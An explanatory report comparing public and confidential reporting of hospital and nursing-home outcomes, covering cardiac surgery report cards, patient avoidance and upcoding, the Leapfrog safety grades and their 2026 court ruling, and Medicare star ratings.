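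If surgeons avoid high-risk patients, a study that follows only patients who had surgery can show an improvement even when more patients die overall. Suppose 100 patients need surgery. Ninety have a 2% chance of dying in the operation and ten have a 20% chance, so a surgeon who operates on all of them can expect 3.8 deaths. If the surgeon refuses the ten, the death rate among those who have surgery falls from 3.8% to 2%. But if the ten have a 35% chance of dying without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 rises to 5.3.

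Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tried to avoid this error in *Is More Information Better?* by following elderly people who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, hospitals have little control over which of these patients arrive. The researchers used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in all other states, and then with those in only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey.

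They measured how sick patients were by how much Medicare had spent on their hospital care in the previous year. This measure is crude, because most of the heart attack patients had no such spending, but surgeons could not change it by filling in a form differently.

| Average hospital spending in the year before admission, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Three nearby states |
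|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients in the two reporting states became healthier by this measure. This is hard to reconcile with New York's own data, in which bypass patients seemed to become much sicker between 1989 and 1992. The two sources cover different years and age groups, and past spending misses many illnesses. Still, the contrast makes it less likely that the recorded rise in illness was real.

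Dranove and colleagues also found that patients within each hospital became more alike in how sick they were, and that teaching hospitals received more of the severely ill heart attack patients. This suggests that the report cards helped match the sickest patients with hospitals better able to treat them, although the study used teaching status as a stand-in for quality.

The sickest patients fared worse overall. Among heart attack patients who had also been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, compared with a usual rate of 9.4%. They also had more repeat heart attacks. The evidence that more of them died was weaker, appearing in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them. Hospital costs rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues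 concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

The study is least convincing on how the harm came about. In the main comparison, the sickest patients had about as many bypass operations as before. They waited longer for treatment and had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a tube and balloon instead of operating. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive procedures. That is plausible, but the link is indirect because bypass report cards did not count angioplasty deaths. In the comparison with the three nearby states, the sickest patients did have fewer bypass operations.

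#### What doctors said about refusing patients

Many doctors said they had become more cautious. In a survey of Pennsylvania specialists that Schneider and Epstein published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. In a New York survey reported by American Medical News (2005), almost 80% of doctors who performed angioplasties said publication influenced their decisions about high-risk patients.

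Surveys like these can exaggerate the problem, since doctors who dislike report cards have a reason to say that the cards harm patients. But surgeons gain nothing personally by admitting that they turn away people who need surgery, and the cardiologists' answers support theirs.

Refusing a high-risk patient can improve the patient's care if a weaker surgeon refuses and a stronger one accepts. O. Wayne Isom, a New York heart surgeon, told American Medical News that surgeons who were uncomfortable with high-risk patients should refer them to surgeons who were not. Refusal harms patients when no surgeon accepts them or when finding one takes too long.

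#### What happened when New York stopped counting some deaths

In 2006 New York began leaving patients in cardiogenic shock out of its public reports. These patients have dangerously low blood pressure and are very likely to die, but surgery may be their best chance. The health department wanted doctors to be able to treat them without worrying about their own published results. The change affected only about 1% of heart operations between 2013 and 2015.

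It may have mattered more for angioplasty, for which New York also publishes death rates. *Excluding high-risk cardiac patients from public reporting improves outcomes* (Mathias, 2016) describes a study of 45,000 patients. After New York excluded patients whose heart attack had caused shock from its public reports, doctors were 28% more likely to perform an angioplasty on them, and deaths among them fell by 24%. This is good evidence that public reporting had discouraged doctors from treating these patients, because New York went on reporting other cases.

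The fall in deaths is harder to interpret, because doctors now had a reason to classify more patients as in shock. Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* describes research in which one test that can qualify a patient for the exclusion became more common among shock patients after 2006, although doctors were using it less for heart attack patients generally. The test may have been good care. But if doctors began to count milder cases as shock, the death rate for shock would fall even if treatment stayed the same. An exclusion meant to stop doctors from avoiding hard cases can therefore give them a new way to misreport.

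### Evidence that care improved

Defenders of the report cards cite a study by Peterson and colleagues at Duke University that used national Medicare data from 1987 to 1992. Deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's patients, compared with 19% nationally. California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* reports that the researchers found no evidence that access to surgery had declined, and *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* reports that they found no evidence that high-risk patients had to leave the state.

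Omoigui and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more high-risk patients were coming from New York to the Cleveland Clinic, a leading heart hospital in Ohio. Their finding and Peterson's could both be right, because one famous hospital can attract more of a state's difficult cases without more patients leaving the state overall. Peterson's data are better evidence about access in general, at least for older people.

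Dranove and colleagues agree that deaths fell among patients who had surgery. When they applied their own methods to bypass patients alone, they found that the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point, which they attribute to surgeons choosing healthier patients.

Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, looked at a longer period, from 1991 to 1999, and compared hospitals within New York. After the state first identified a hospital as having a significantly high death rate, the hospital's risk-adjusted rate fell over the next year by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.82%. Most of that improvement lasted for three years. These hospitals also treated about five fewer bypass patients a month, a drop equal to 10% of a typical hospital's total. The decline was among relatively healthy patients, and the number of high-risk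 patients did not change.

If these hospitals had refused hard cases for fear of a bad score, they should have lost high-risk patients instead. The finding is therefore some of the best evidence against widespread avoidance, although it does not rule out that surgeons across the whole state had become more cautious. The improvement in death rates is less certain, because some of it may be the usual drift back towards the average, and Cutler and colleagues relied on risk factors that the hospitals recorded themselves. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of the research, cites a less encouraging study of Cleveland hospitals, in which a bad public result for any of six conditions was not significantly related to later changes in death rates.

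Individual hospitals provide more direct evidence of better care. Zhang describes a New York hospital that reviewed its results and found that its best surgeon was fully booked with routine operations, while most of the urgent and difficult cases were going to two surgeons with little training in adult heart surgery. The hospital hired another surgeon for routine work, gave the best surgeon more time for hard cases, and told the other two to stop doing bypasses. Neither upcoding nor avoidance can explain that change, but a few such stories are not enough to establish how common it was.

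A study of New York by Jha and Epstein also found that 20% of the surgeons in the lowest-rated quarter stopped doing bypass surgery after a report card came out, compared with 5% of the rest, according to MDedge. Patients probably benefited overall from weak surgeons leaving, though some who left may have been rated poorly because of bad luck.

Naming surgeons may have made it harder for hospitals to give their sickest patients to their best surgeons. Doing so should lower a hospital's overall death rate, but those surgeons may object if the deaths appear beside their own names. Zhang found that hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn began to match patients this way after the state published hospital results, and that the effect weakened once surgeons' results came out. There was no clear effect statewide, so the finding may apply only where hospitals compete intensely.

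### Why researchers still disagree

Studies of patients who had surgery tend to find that report cards saved lives, whereas Dranove and colleagues studied heart attack patients who might have needed surgery and found harm. Their approach is better for detecting avoidance, but only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had recently had a heart attack, so the study provides little evidence about the rest.

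The studies also measure illness differently. New York's records are detailed, but hospitals write them and gain from recording more risk factors. Medicare spending is harder to manipulate, but two patients who spent nothing on hospital care last year may be in very different health. No study has had a measure that is both detailed and beyond the hospitals' control.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the report cards, because bypass surgery was becoming safer across the country. Ghali and colleagues found that New York's death rate did not fall significantly faster between 1990 and 1992 than that of Massachusetts, which had no report cards. Peterson and colleagues found that it fell faster than the national average, so the answer depends partly on where New York is compared with. Dranove and colleagues had only two reporting states, and anything else that changed in both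 around the same time could have affected their results. Their data also end in 1994, too early to show benefits that take years to appear, such as weak surgeons leaving and hospitals retraining their staff.

Finally, besides publishing results, New York gave hospitals detailed comparisons with their peers, sent experts to some of those with problems, and could ask the worst performers to suspend surgery. According to *Cardiac surgery report cards*, a review that compares public reporting with confidential programmes, it is unclear whether death rates fell because of publication or because hospitals developed better ways of monitoring and improving their own care.

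## Hospitals given public results compared with hospitals given private ones

New York combined publicity with private feedback. Studies elsewhere come closer to separating their effects.

| Place | What the researchers compared | Random assignment | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Public report, private report and no report | Only between private report and no report | Effort and patient outcomes |
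| Ontario, heart attacks and heart failure | An early public report and a later one | Yes | Effort, treatment and patient outcomes |
| Ontario, bypass surgery | No reports, then confidential ones, then public ones | No | Patient outcomes |
| New York and Michigan, angioplasty | Public reports and a confidential registry | No | Treatment choices and patient outcomes |
| Northern New England, bypass surgery | Before and after a joint improvement programme | No | Patient outcomes |

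None of these studies measured whether hospitals reported truthfully, though some of them offer clues.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care jointly, published ratings of 24 hospitals in south central Wisconsin. It rated the hospitals as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications, and listed the best ones first. The report came as an insert in the Madison newspaper, and some employers sent it to their workers' homes.

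Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. They could not randomly assign the 24 hospitals in the public report, which were the ones in the Alliance's area. Hospitals in the three groups were similar in size and earlier results. But the public group was used to dealing with the Alliance, which paid for some of its patients, and was told more than the private group about how other hospitals had performed. Publicity may therefore not be the only reason the two groups behaved differently.

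The researchers surveyed the hospitals about nine months later. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) followed the hospitals' results for two years, concentrating on childbirth, where the original ratings had varied most.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in childbirth care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
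| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low-scoring hospitals still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Nearly two-thirds of 12 |

The low-scoring hospitals in the private group knew as much about their own childbirth results as those in the public group, but far fewer acted on them. This is the clearest evidence that hospitals find private results easier to ignore, although it comes from only 34 hospitals.

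The advantage of publicity is less clear across all the hospitals. After adjusting for size, Hibbard and colleagues found that the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, and that both improved more than the group with no report. Without one large hospital in the public group, whose rating had fallen, the public group improved most and the private group came second. But that hospital's decline after the public report is also evidence, so the analysis that includes it deserves at least as much weight. In both analyses, hospitals given private reports improved more than those given none, a comparison based on random assignment, although private reports did little for the hospitals with the worst scores.

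Publishing the results seems to have worked by making hospitals worry about their reputations, since no hospital lost a significant share of its patients. Managers at low-scoring hospitals whose results were published expected the report to damage their hospital's image but not its market share.

#### Clues about honesty

The hospitals reported their own improvement activities, and a hospital with a bad rating in the newspaper had more reason to say it was working to improve. Hibbard and colleagues cite visible projects that followed, including a statewide campaign to prevent bleeding after birth, as a sign that the hospitals' answers were accurate.

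The ratings also depended on how hospitals coded their patients' records. When the researchers asked the public group how their scores would improve, 62% mentioned better care, but 15% expected to improve only by changing their coding. Some of that 15% may have meant correcting omissions. The researchers did not ask the private group this question, so there is no way to tell from the answers whether publicity made hospitals more willing to change their coding.

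Staff at hospitals given public results also trusted the data less. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its validity at 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 in the private group. Within the public group, hospitals with worse childbirth scores trusted the data less, but the other two groups showed no such pattern. Some staff may have been making excuses for an embarrassing result, while others may have examined the data more closely and found real faults.

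### A randomised trial in Ontario

Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, randomly divided 86 Ontario hospital organisations into two groups. They published the first group's results in January 2004, and television, radio and newspapers covered them widely. They published the second group's results in September 2005 without a press release. The report cards showed how often patients received recommended care, such as aspirin within six hours of arriving with a heart attack, but not each hospital's death rate.

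This trial compares early publication with late publication, not public results with private ones. The first group received its results only three months before the public did, so the trial cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of feedback.

In the early group, 73% of hospitals said they had started at least one project to improve heart attack care in response to the report card, compared with 47% in the late group. But care improved by similar amounts in both groups. The share of recommended heart attack care that hospitals provided rose from 57.4% to 65.6% in the early group and from 56.5% to 63.6% in the late group. There was no significant difference in heart failure care either.

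The early hospitals may not have exaggerated. Many focused on a few treatments, which would barely change an average of twelve indicators, and several late hospitals began their own projects after hearing about the first report card. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the Wisconsin survey, because hospitals can report much more activity without measurably improving average care.

The death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, after adjusting for earlier death rates. Tu and colleagues suggest that many small local changes may together have caused the difference, but accept that it could be due to chance. That is a serious possibility because the difference was only just statistically significant and they tested many outcomes.

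The researchers hired nurses to collect the data from patients' records, partly because hospitals had manipulated figures in other schemes. This makes the results more trustworthy, but the trial cannot show whether public or private reporting makes hospitals more honest, because the hospitals did not report the data themselves. The process was also slow, and the first report card described care from roughly three to five years before it appeared.

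### Ontario's bypass results, first private and then public

Ontario introduced confidential reports on bypass surgery several years before it published the results. *Public versus private institutional performance reporting*, by Guru, Fremes and colleagues, covers 67,693 patients who had surgery between 1991 and 2002. The risk-adjusted death rate was 29% lower in the years of confidential reporting, 1994 to 1998, than in the years before hospitals received any reports. It did not fall further between 1999 and 2001, when the results were public.

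Bypass surgery was becoming safer in many places, but deaths in hospital fell significantly faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada during the confidential period. The share of patients readmitted within 30 days, which the reports did not cover, did not fall. Both facts make it more likely that the reports contributed to the drop in deaths.

The study is weaker evidence that publicity adds nothing. Hospitals may have made the easiest improvements before their results became public, leaving less room for further improvement. Ontario's hospitals also had little need to compete for patients, so a bad public result may have harmed them less than it would harm an American hospital. The study measured deaths rather than honesty. If hospitals recorded more illness once they began receiving reports, as New York's did, part of the 29% fall could come from the adjustment for patients' illness.

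### Angioplasty in New York and Michigan

New York publishes death rates for angioplasty, whereas Michigan's hospitals share theirs in a confidential registry. Moscucci, Eagle and colleagues (2005), in *Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions*, compared 69,048 patients in New York with 11,374 at eight Michigan hospitals. ("Percutaneous coronary intervention" is the medical name for angioplasty.)

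| | New York | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated for a heart attack | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| Patients in cardiogenic shock | 0.38% | 2.56% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 0.83% | 1.54% |

Patients in New York were about half as likely to die, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The unadjusted rates alone would have made New York's doctors look much better.

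The researchers suggest that New York's doctors may have avoided high-risk patients because they feared the published figures. The comparison cannot prove this, because the states differ in other ways and eight hospitals may not represent Michigan. Better evidence is that high-risk angioplasties rose 28% in New York after the state stopped counting patients in shock, but only 9% in a group of other states that included Michigan, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2016). However, Healio (2016) reports that such patients in New York were still less likely to receive invasive treatment than those in states without public reporting.

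*Collaborative quality improvement vs public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention* (2015) repeats the comparison with more than 50,000 patients from each state, treated in 2011 and 2012. New York's doctors were still treating fewer high-risk patients. This time, when the researchers matched similar patients from the two states, the odds of dying in hospital were 28% lower in New York. Publicity may have improved care there, or New York's doctors may have turned away patients who were frailer than their records showed, which matching on those records could not correct for. The paper suggests combining the two approaches to protect access for the sickest patients while keeping up the pressure to improve.

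### What made private feedback work

The Northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group began in 1987 as an alliance of hospitals in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont. Its members compared their bypass results with one another but did not rank themselves in public. They also trained doctors in how to improve care and sent them to observe other hospitals. The group's researchers studied more than 15,000 operations up to 1993 and concluded that the programme had significantly reduced deaths. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, by Ghali, Ash and colleagues, used a comparison with Massachusetts to question both this claim and New York's, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

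A surgeon who learns that 5% of his patients die, compared with 3% of his colleagues', still doesn't know what to change. Visiting a better hospital's operating theatre for a day may show him. In 1996 the programme covered five hospitals, and an observer quoted in Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives* thought it could work for others that wanted to cooperate. Managed Care's *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care* later described a group of nine hospitals that had made dozens of visits.

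Michigan's registry shows how much work it takes to make private results credible. Its organisers define every item of data in advance, so a hospital cannot look better by counting complications more narrowly than its peers. Auditors check a random 2% of procedures and review the records of every patient who dies in hospital, according to *The Association between Contrast Dose and Renal Complications Post PCI* (Kooiman, Seth and colleagues, 2014). Hospitals receive detailed quarterly and annual reports.

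Doctors run the registry, and each hospital names one to lead its improvement work. An insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, pays for the registry but does not see its data or set its goals, according to *Use of a Heart Team in Decision-Making*. A hospital can therefore report a bad result without giving the insurer a reason to pay it less.

*Reforming Cardiovascular Care in the United States* describes one result of this cooperation. During an angioplasty, doctors inject a dye that can harm the kidneys. By pooling their data, the Michigan researchers found a dose above which the risk of acute kidney failure was six times as high. A single hospital could not easily have found this pattern because the complication was too rare. Hospitals began calculating each patient's limit before the procedure, and significantly fewer patients needed dialysis.

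The low-scoring Wisconsin hospitals that received private reports had much less support than the hospitals in northern New England and Michigan. Each received a report on its own results, with little about its peers and no programme for working with those peers. This may explain why most did not respond, whereas the hospitals in northern New England and Michigan did. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving some hospitals private reports alone and others private reports with audits and visits.

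Publishing results without this kind of support may not achieve much either. In Japan, groups of hospitals joined a government project in which they chose their own indicators and published the results themselves, which is closer to a self-report than to a scorecard. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* (Yamana, Kodan and colleagues, 2018) compared 135 of these hospitals with 135 similar ones that did not report. Over a period of up to three years, 13.2% of heart attack patients died in each set of hospitals, and reporting made no detectable difference to the trend.

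### Whether hospitals were more candid in private

Surgeons have long discussed complications and deaths in private meetings. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes these meetings as a way to learn from mistakes rather than assign blame. Michigan's hospitals went further by reviewing deaths after angioplasty on a standard form and sending the anonymous results to the registry.

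*Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* (Moroni, Seth and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,163 of these reviews from 39 hospitals. In each case, a committee of cardiologists or a doctor who had not performed the procedure judged why the patient had died. The reviewers judged that complications of the procedure had contributed to 20% of the deaths. They rated about 10% of the deaths as more than slightly preventable, and in 30% of the preventable deaths they judged angioplasty rarely appropriate for such a patient.

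These are serious admissions, and a hospital would probably hesitate to publish them under its own name. But the reviewers were judging their colleagues and called only one death strongly preventable. The hospitals also left 16% of their deaths unreviewed. Many of the patients had arrived extremely ill, so the reviewers may well have been right that little could have saved them. Outside doctors would have to review the same records to find out whether the hospitals had been frank or lenient.

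Confidentiality also doesn't remove every reason to manipulate data, since surgeons may care as much about what their colleagues think as about what the public thinks. In a survey of Ontario heart surgeons by Guru, Naylor and colleagues, 84% considered routine upcoding a weakness of the province's performance reports. The survey collected opinions rather than counts of false records, and Ontario had already begun publishing hospitals' results, so it cannot show whether upcoding was less common when the reports were confidential.

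Researchers could answer that question by randomly assigning hospitals to public or private reporting, having the same outside auditors check a sample of records from each, and counting the errors that made a hospital look better. New York and Michigan both audit their data, but none of these studies compares how often auditors in the two states found such errors.

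## Hospital and nursing-home grades built on self-reported safety practices

A hospital can dispute how ill a patient was, but it can hardly leave a death out of its records. It can much more easily misreport its safety practices, such as whether nurses scan a patient's wristband before giving a drug. Two American schemes, one for hospitals and one for nursing homes, have for years used self-reports like these in public grades, as AI safety scorecards now do. In 2016, England ranked hospitals on their openness.

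### How Leapfrog grades a hospital

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that presses hospitals to be safer, has run a voluntary survey since 2001. Since 2012 it has graded hospitals from A to F, and it now updates the grades twice a year. A judge's order attached to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026) explains the method. Half of the grade depends on what happened to patients, such as infections and falls, and the other half on safety practices. The make-up of that second half changes if a hospital declines the survey.

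| Part of the 2024 grade | Hospital answers the survey | Hospital declines |
|---|---|---|
| Patient outcomes | 50% | 50% |
| Five practice measures from Medicare data | 15% | 19% |
| Computerised prescribing, barcode checks on drugs, intensive-care staffing and hand hygiene | 24%, from its answers | 31%, often from scores Leapfrog assigns |
| Three "safe practices", including leadership and the nursing workforce | 11%, from its answers | Left out |

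A hospital that takes part therefore supplies the evidence for 35% of its grade by describing its own practices.

Leapfrog has changed how it treats hospitals that decline to participate. It used to look for a hospital's recent scores on the four measures in the third row. If it found none, it assumed the hospital was average for its type on three of the four, so a hospital with poor practices could score better by not participating. From autumn 2024, it instead assigned the lowest score any participant had received on each measure. These scores totaled 60 points out of a possible 400. The average participant had 362 points in spring 2025, and no participant had the lowest score on all four measures.

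### Near-perfect answers

Smith, Reichert and colleagues (2017), in *Dissecting Leapfrog*, compared hospitals' 2013 answers about their safe practices with the infection rates they had to report to Medicare, and with Medicare's penalties for readmissions and for harm that patients suffered in hospital. The answers were heavily skewed towards the positive and had little association with any of these measures.

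This result means that patients could learn little about their risk of infection from the hospitals' answers, but it doesn't prove that hospitals were lying. When nearly every hospital reports a near-perfect score, the small differences that remain cannot predict much, even if every answer is true. Meddings, one of the researchers, pointed out in Michigan Medicine's *Honesty May Not Be the Best Policy for Hospital Safety Grades* that measures of this kind can "top out" once most hospitals adopt a practice. A hospital can also have a sound policy on leadership and still insert catheters badly.

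Smith and colleagues also examined what a hospital gained by reporting on its safe practices. In 2013, Leapfrog left these practices out of the grades of 1,080 hospitals that had not reported on them. The researchers recalculated the grades as if all these hospitals had reported the same score.

| Score given to every silent hospital | Effect on their grades |
|---|---|
| The highest that any hospital reported | 54% rose by at least one letter |
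| The median | 49% rose by at least one letter |
| The 10th percentile | 54% fell by at least one letter |
| The 1st percentile | 98% fell by at least one letter |

Hospitals with typical answers often gained by taking part in the survey, but those with several gaps to admit often did better by staying out. Smith told Michigan Medicine that the method penalised hospitals for reporting anything less than perfect. The calculation shows the incentive but not how many hospitals acted on it. Some may have stayed out because the survey was long, and others may have admitted their gaps anyway.

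The Leapfrog Group (2026) verifies data on site at some hospitals and has a procedure for correcting a survey afterwards. Hospitals must also affirm that their answers are accurate and test their prescribing software with made-up patients and dangerous orders, which is harder to fake than an answer about policy. How much these checks improve the answers' trustworthiness depends on how many hospitals Leapfrog visits and how often it finds errors that made hospitals look better than they were.

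The overall grade also agrees poorly with Medicare's star ratings for hospitals. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* found that the two differed by at least one level for 70% of hospitals, with a correlation of 0.37. Some disagreement is expected because Medicare's stars cover more than safety.

### The Florida hospitals that refused to answer

Five hospitals in Palm Beach County, Florida, all owned by Tenet Healthcare, stopped answering Leapfrog's survey during the Covid-19 pandemic. One chief executive said they needed the staff elsewhere. In spring 2024 Leapfrog gave each of them a C or a D. That autumn, under the new rule, it gave each a D or an F. In April 2025 the hospitals sued Leapfrog under Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices.

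Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals in March 2026, after a five-day trial. He found that the change had "no scientific basis" and that Leapfrog had misled the public about it. Leapfrog said on its website that the grade reflected a hospital's safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey". Readers had to click through to an individual measure and find the explanation in a long technical document to learn that a score was assigned.

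The Leapfrog Group's *How Safe is Your Hospital?* describes the change as in line with its expert panel's recommendations. The judge found that the panel had discussed how to handle missing data but never voted on the change. Panel member Patrick Romano had written to colleagues that if the goal was to penalise hospitals for not taking part, "you might as well do so in a clear and unmistakable manner".

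The trial did not settle how much the assigned scores had hurt the five hospitals. Leapfrog's expert removed the four disputed measures and found that the hospitals' grades stayed poor. The hospitals' expert gave non-participants the average participant's score on all seven missing measures and reached a different conclusion. The judge rejected the first calculation because Leapfrog's own rules would not have let it grade a hospital with that many missing measures. But the second calculation is generous, since it assumes that non-participants were as good as participants said they were. Even the hospitals' strongest evidence of good practice, a score of 370 out of 400 in 2021, came from their own survey answers.

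The new rule probably persuaded some hospitals to answer. Participation rose from 64% in 2023 to 73% before the change, and to 79% after it. The first increase is harder to attribute to the penalty, although some hospitals may have seen it coming. Romano's own hospital, UC Davis, got a D and chose to keep taking part after pressure from other University of California hospitals. These figures don't measure whether the new participants answered honestly, and a hospital that joins to avoid an F has a strong incentive to make its answers look good.

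#### Where the case stands

The judge ordered Leapfrog to remove the five hospitals' grades and to tell its paying licensees that a court had found the change "deceptive and unfair", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*. Leapfrog then stopped grading non-participants nationwide. In June the judge rejected its challenge to his decision, Mayer (2026) reported in *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*. The Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief with the federal appeals court on 10 September.

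Florida separately sued Leapfrog and its chief executive, Leah Binder, on 20 November. *Florida Sues Leapfrog Over 'Bogus' Grades Given West Boca, Delray Hospitals* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Binder approved the change about two weeks after learning that Leapfrog was heading for a shortfall of roughly $540,000. Hospitals pay Leapfrog $6,700 to $29,900 a year for a licence to advertise their grades, and these licences brought in more than $4 million in fiscal 2025. No court has ruled on these allegations. Even so, a grader that sells licences to the hospitals it grades has a financial interest in how many get good grades.

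Hospitals have not obviously left in large numbers since the penalty was dropped, but it is too soon to judge. Leapfrog withheld grades from 450 non-participants in spring 2026 and from 447 that autumn, about 16% of the hospitals in its calculations, according to *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026). A hospital kept its autumn grade if it had answered either the 2025 or the 2026 survey, so the 447 would not yet include one that dropped out after the ruling.

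### Whether a grader should penalise silence

Leapfrog argued that its old rule let hospitals that didn't answer the survey benefit from the good scores of those that did. It also suspected that hospitals decline because they have something to hide. This is the economists' unravelling argument, and it has the same weakness here. Binder herself testified that the survey takes about two weeks of staff time, so a decent hospital might decline just to avoid the work. Neither Leapfrog nor its expert had checked whether the hospitals that declined were worse on the disputed measures.

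The judge's main objection was that Leapfrog presented a guess as a measurement. Leapfrog compared itself to a teacher who marks down a student for not showing their work, and the judge replied that these hospitals had never enrolled in the class. He thought even a score of zero would have misled patients, because they would take it as a judgment of the hospital's safety. One example in Florida's complaint is a man with a badly broken finger who left one of the hospitals against medical advice. According to the hospital's record, his daughter had read the Leapfrog reviews online.

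Leapfrog's defenders worry more about companies being able to sue graders over harsh marks. On appeal, Leapfrog argues that its grades are opinions protected by the Constitution (Mayer, 2026, *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades*). News organisations have supported Leapfrog, as Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reports. Binder warned in a STAT interview, quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), that the same law could threaten Moody's and Consumer Reports. If graders may not penalise silence at all, the organisations with the most to hide can opt out with few consequences.

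These positions are closer than they appear in the lawsuit. A grader can publish a list of organisations that refused to answer, or mark participation as a separate item, as the Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. Both methods put pressure on organisations to respond without inventing a hand-washing score for those that don't. The judge's reasoning leaves room for the label "declined to report", but might leave less room for a participation mark hidden in an overall safety grade.

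### Nursing homes that marked their own work

Medicare has rated American nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. Homes must report to receive Medicare's money, so the weak point has been the accuracy of their reports. The overall rating combines three parts, and at first the homes supplied the evidence for two of them.

| Part of the rating | Original evidence | Later change |
|---|---|---|
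| Health inspections | Visits by state inspectors | Still inspections |
| Staffing | A form the home filled in, covering two weeks | Daily payroll records, from 2018 |
| Quality of care | The home's own assessments of its residents | Medicare added some measures from hospital and other bills |

The inspection result set the starting point, and the other two parts could each add or remove a star. A home that inspectors gave three stars could therefore reach five by reporting plenty of staff and healthy residents.

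Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, studied nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. They found that homes whose ratings rose tended to earn higher profits, so every home had a reason to improve its reports. They then looked for homes whose self-reported scores rose without the better inspection results that real improvement should bring. Their model identified 6% to 8.5% of homes as likely to have inflated their scores.

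That share may seem small, but it is an estimate based on suspicious patterns rather than a count of false records. Inspectors can miss a real improvement in staffing, so an honest home could look suspicious, while a home that had always exaggerated might not stand out. Most homes may have reported honestly, or the method may have caught only the more obvious cheating.

Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) had better evidence, because they compared nursing homes' reports with hospital bills. A hospital that treats a resident for a hip broken in a fall bills Medicare whether or not the home recorded the fall. The researchers found 150,828 falls with major injuries between 2011 and 2015, of which the homes had reported only 57.5%.

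| Residents | Share of major falls that homes reported |
|---|---|
| Long-stay | 62.9% |
| Short-stay | 47.2% |
| White | 59.0% |
| Non-white | 46.4% |

A low rate of falls on Medicare's website could therefore mean that a home was safe or that it kept poor records. Carelessness probably explains some of the omissions, particularly for short-stay residents, who may never return from hospital to be assessed again. The study does not show how many falls homes would have left out if they had not been rated. But a home that reported every fall looked worse than an equally dangerous one that reported half, so the rating put homes that reported fully at a disadvantage, whatever the reason for the omissions.

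#### What payroll records changed

The old staffing form covered the two weeks before an inspection. Inspections came about once a year, so a nursing home could often guess when one was due and bring in extra nurses. The form might then be accurate for those two weeks but misleading about the rest of the year.

In April 2018 Medicare began to base staffing ratings on daily payroll records. That year, Rau, of Kaiser Health News, compared these records with the homes' own reports for more than 14,000 homes. The payroll records showed lower staffing at seven in ten homes, and the average was 12% lower. The comparison doesn't show whether homes reported false figures or accurate figures for an unusually well-staffed two weeks, but the difference matters little to a family choosing a home.

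Medicare also lowered the staffing ratings of almost 1,400 homes that summer, either because they had too few registered nurses or because they had not supplied the data to show they had enough. Like Leapfrog, Medicare gave its worst mark to organisations that did not report. It was in a much stronger position than Leapfrog to do so, because the law required the homes to report and every employer already has payroll records.

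### England's league table for openness

England's hospital trusts are public organisations that run hospitals and other services. In March 2016 the bodies that oversaw them published a "learning from mistakes" league, which put 230 trusts into four groups. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, wanted staff to report errors without fear of blame. The league drew on records from the national incident reporting system and on the 2015 survey of health service staff, which asked whether they felt safe raising concerns and thought their employer handled errors fairly.

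| Group | Trusts |
|---|---|
| Outstanding levels of openness and transparency | 18 |
| Good levels of openness and transparency | 102 |
| Significant concerns about openness and transparency | 78 |
| Poor reporting culture | 32 |

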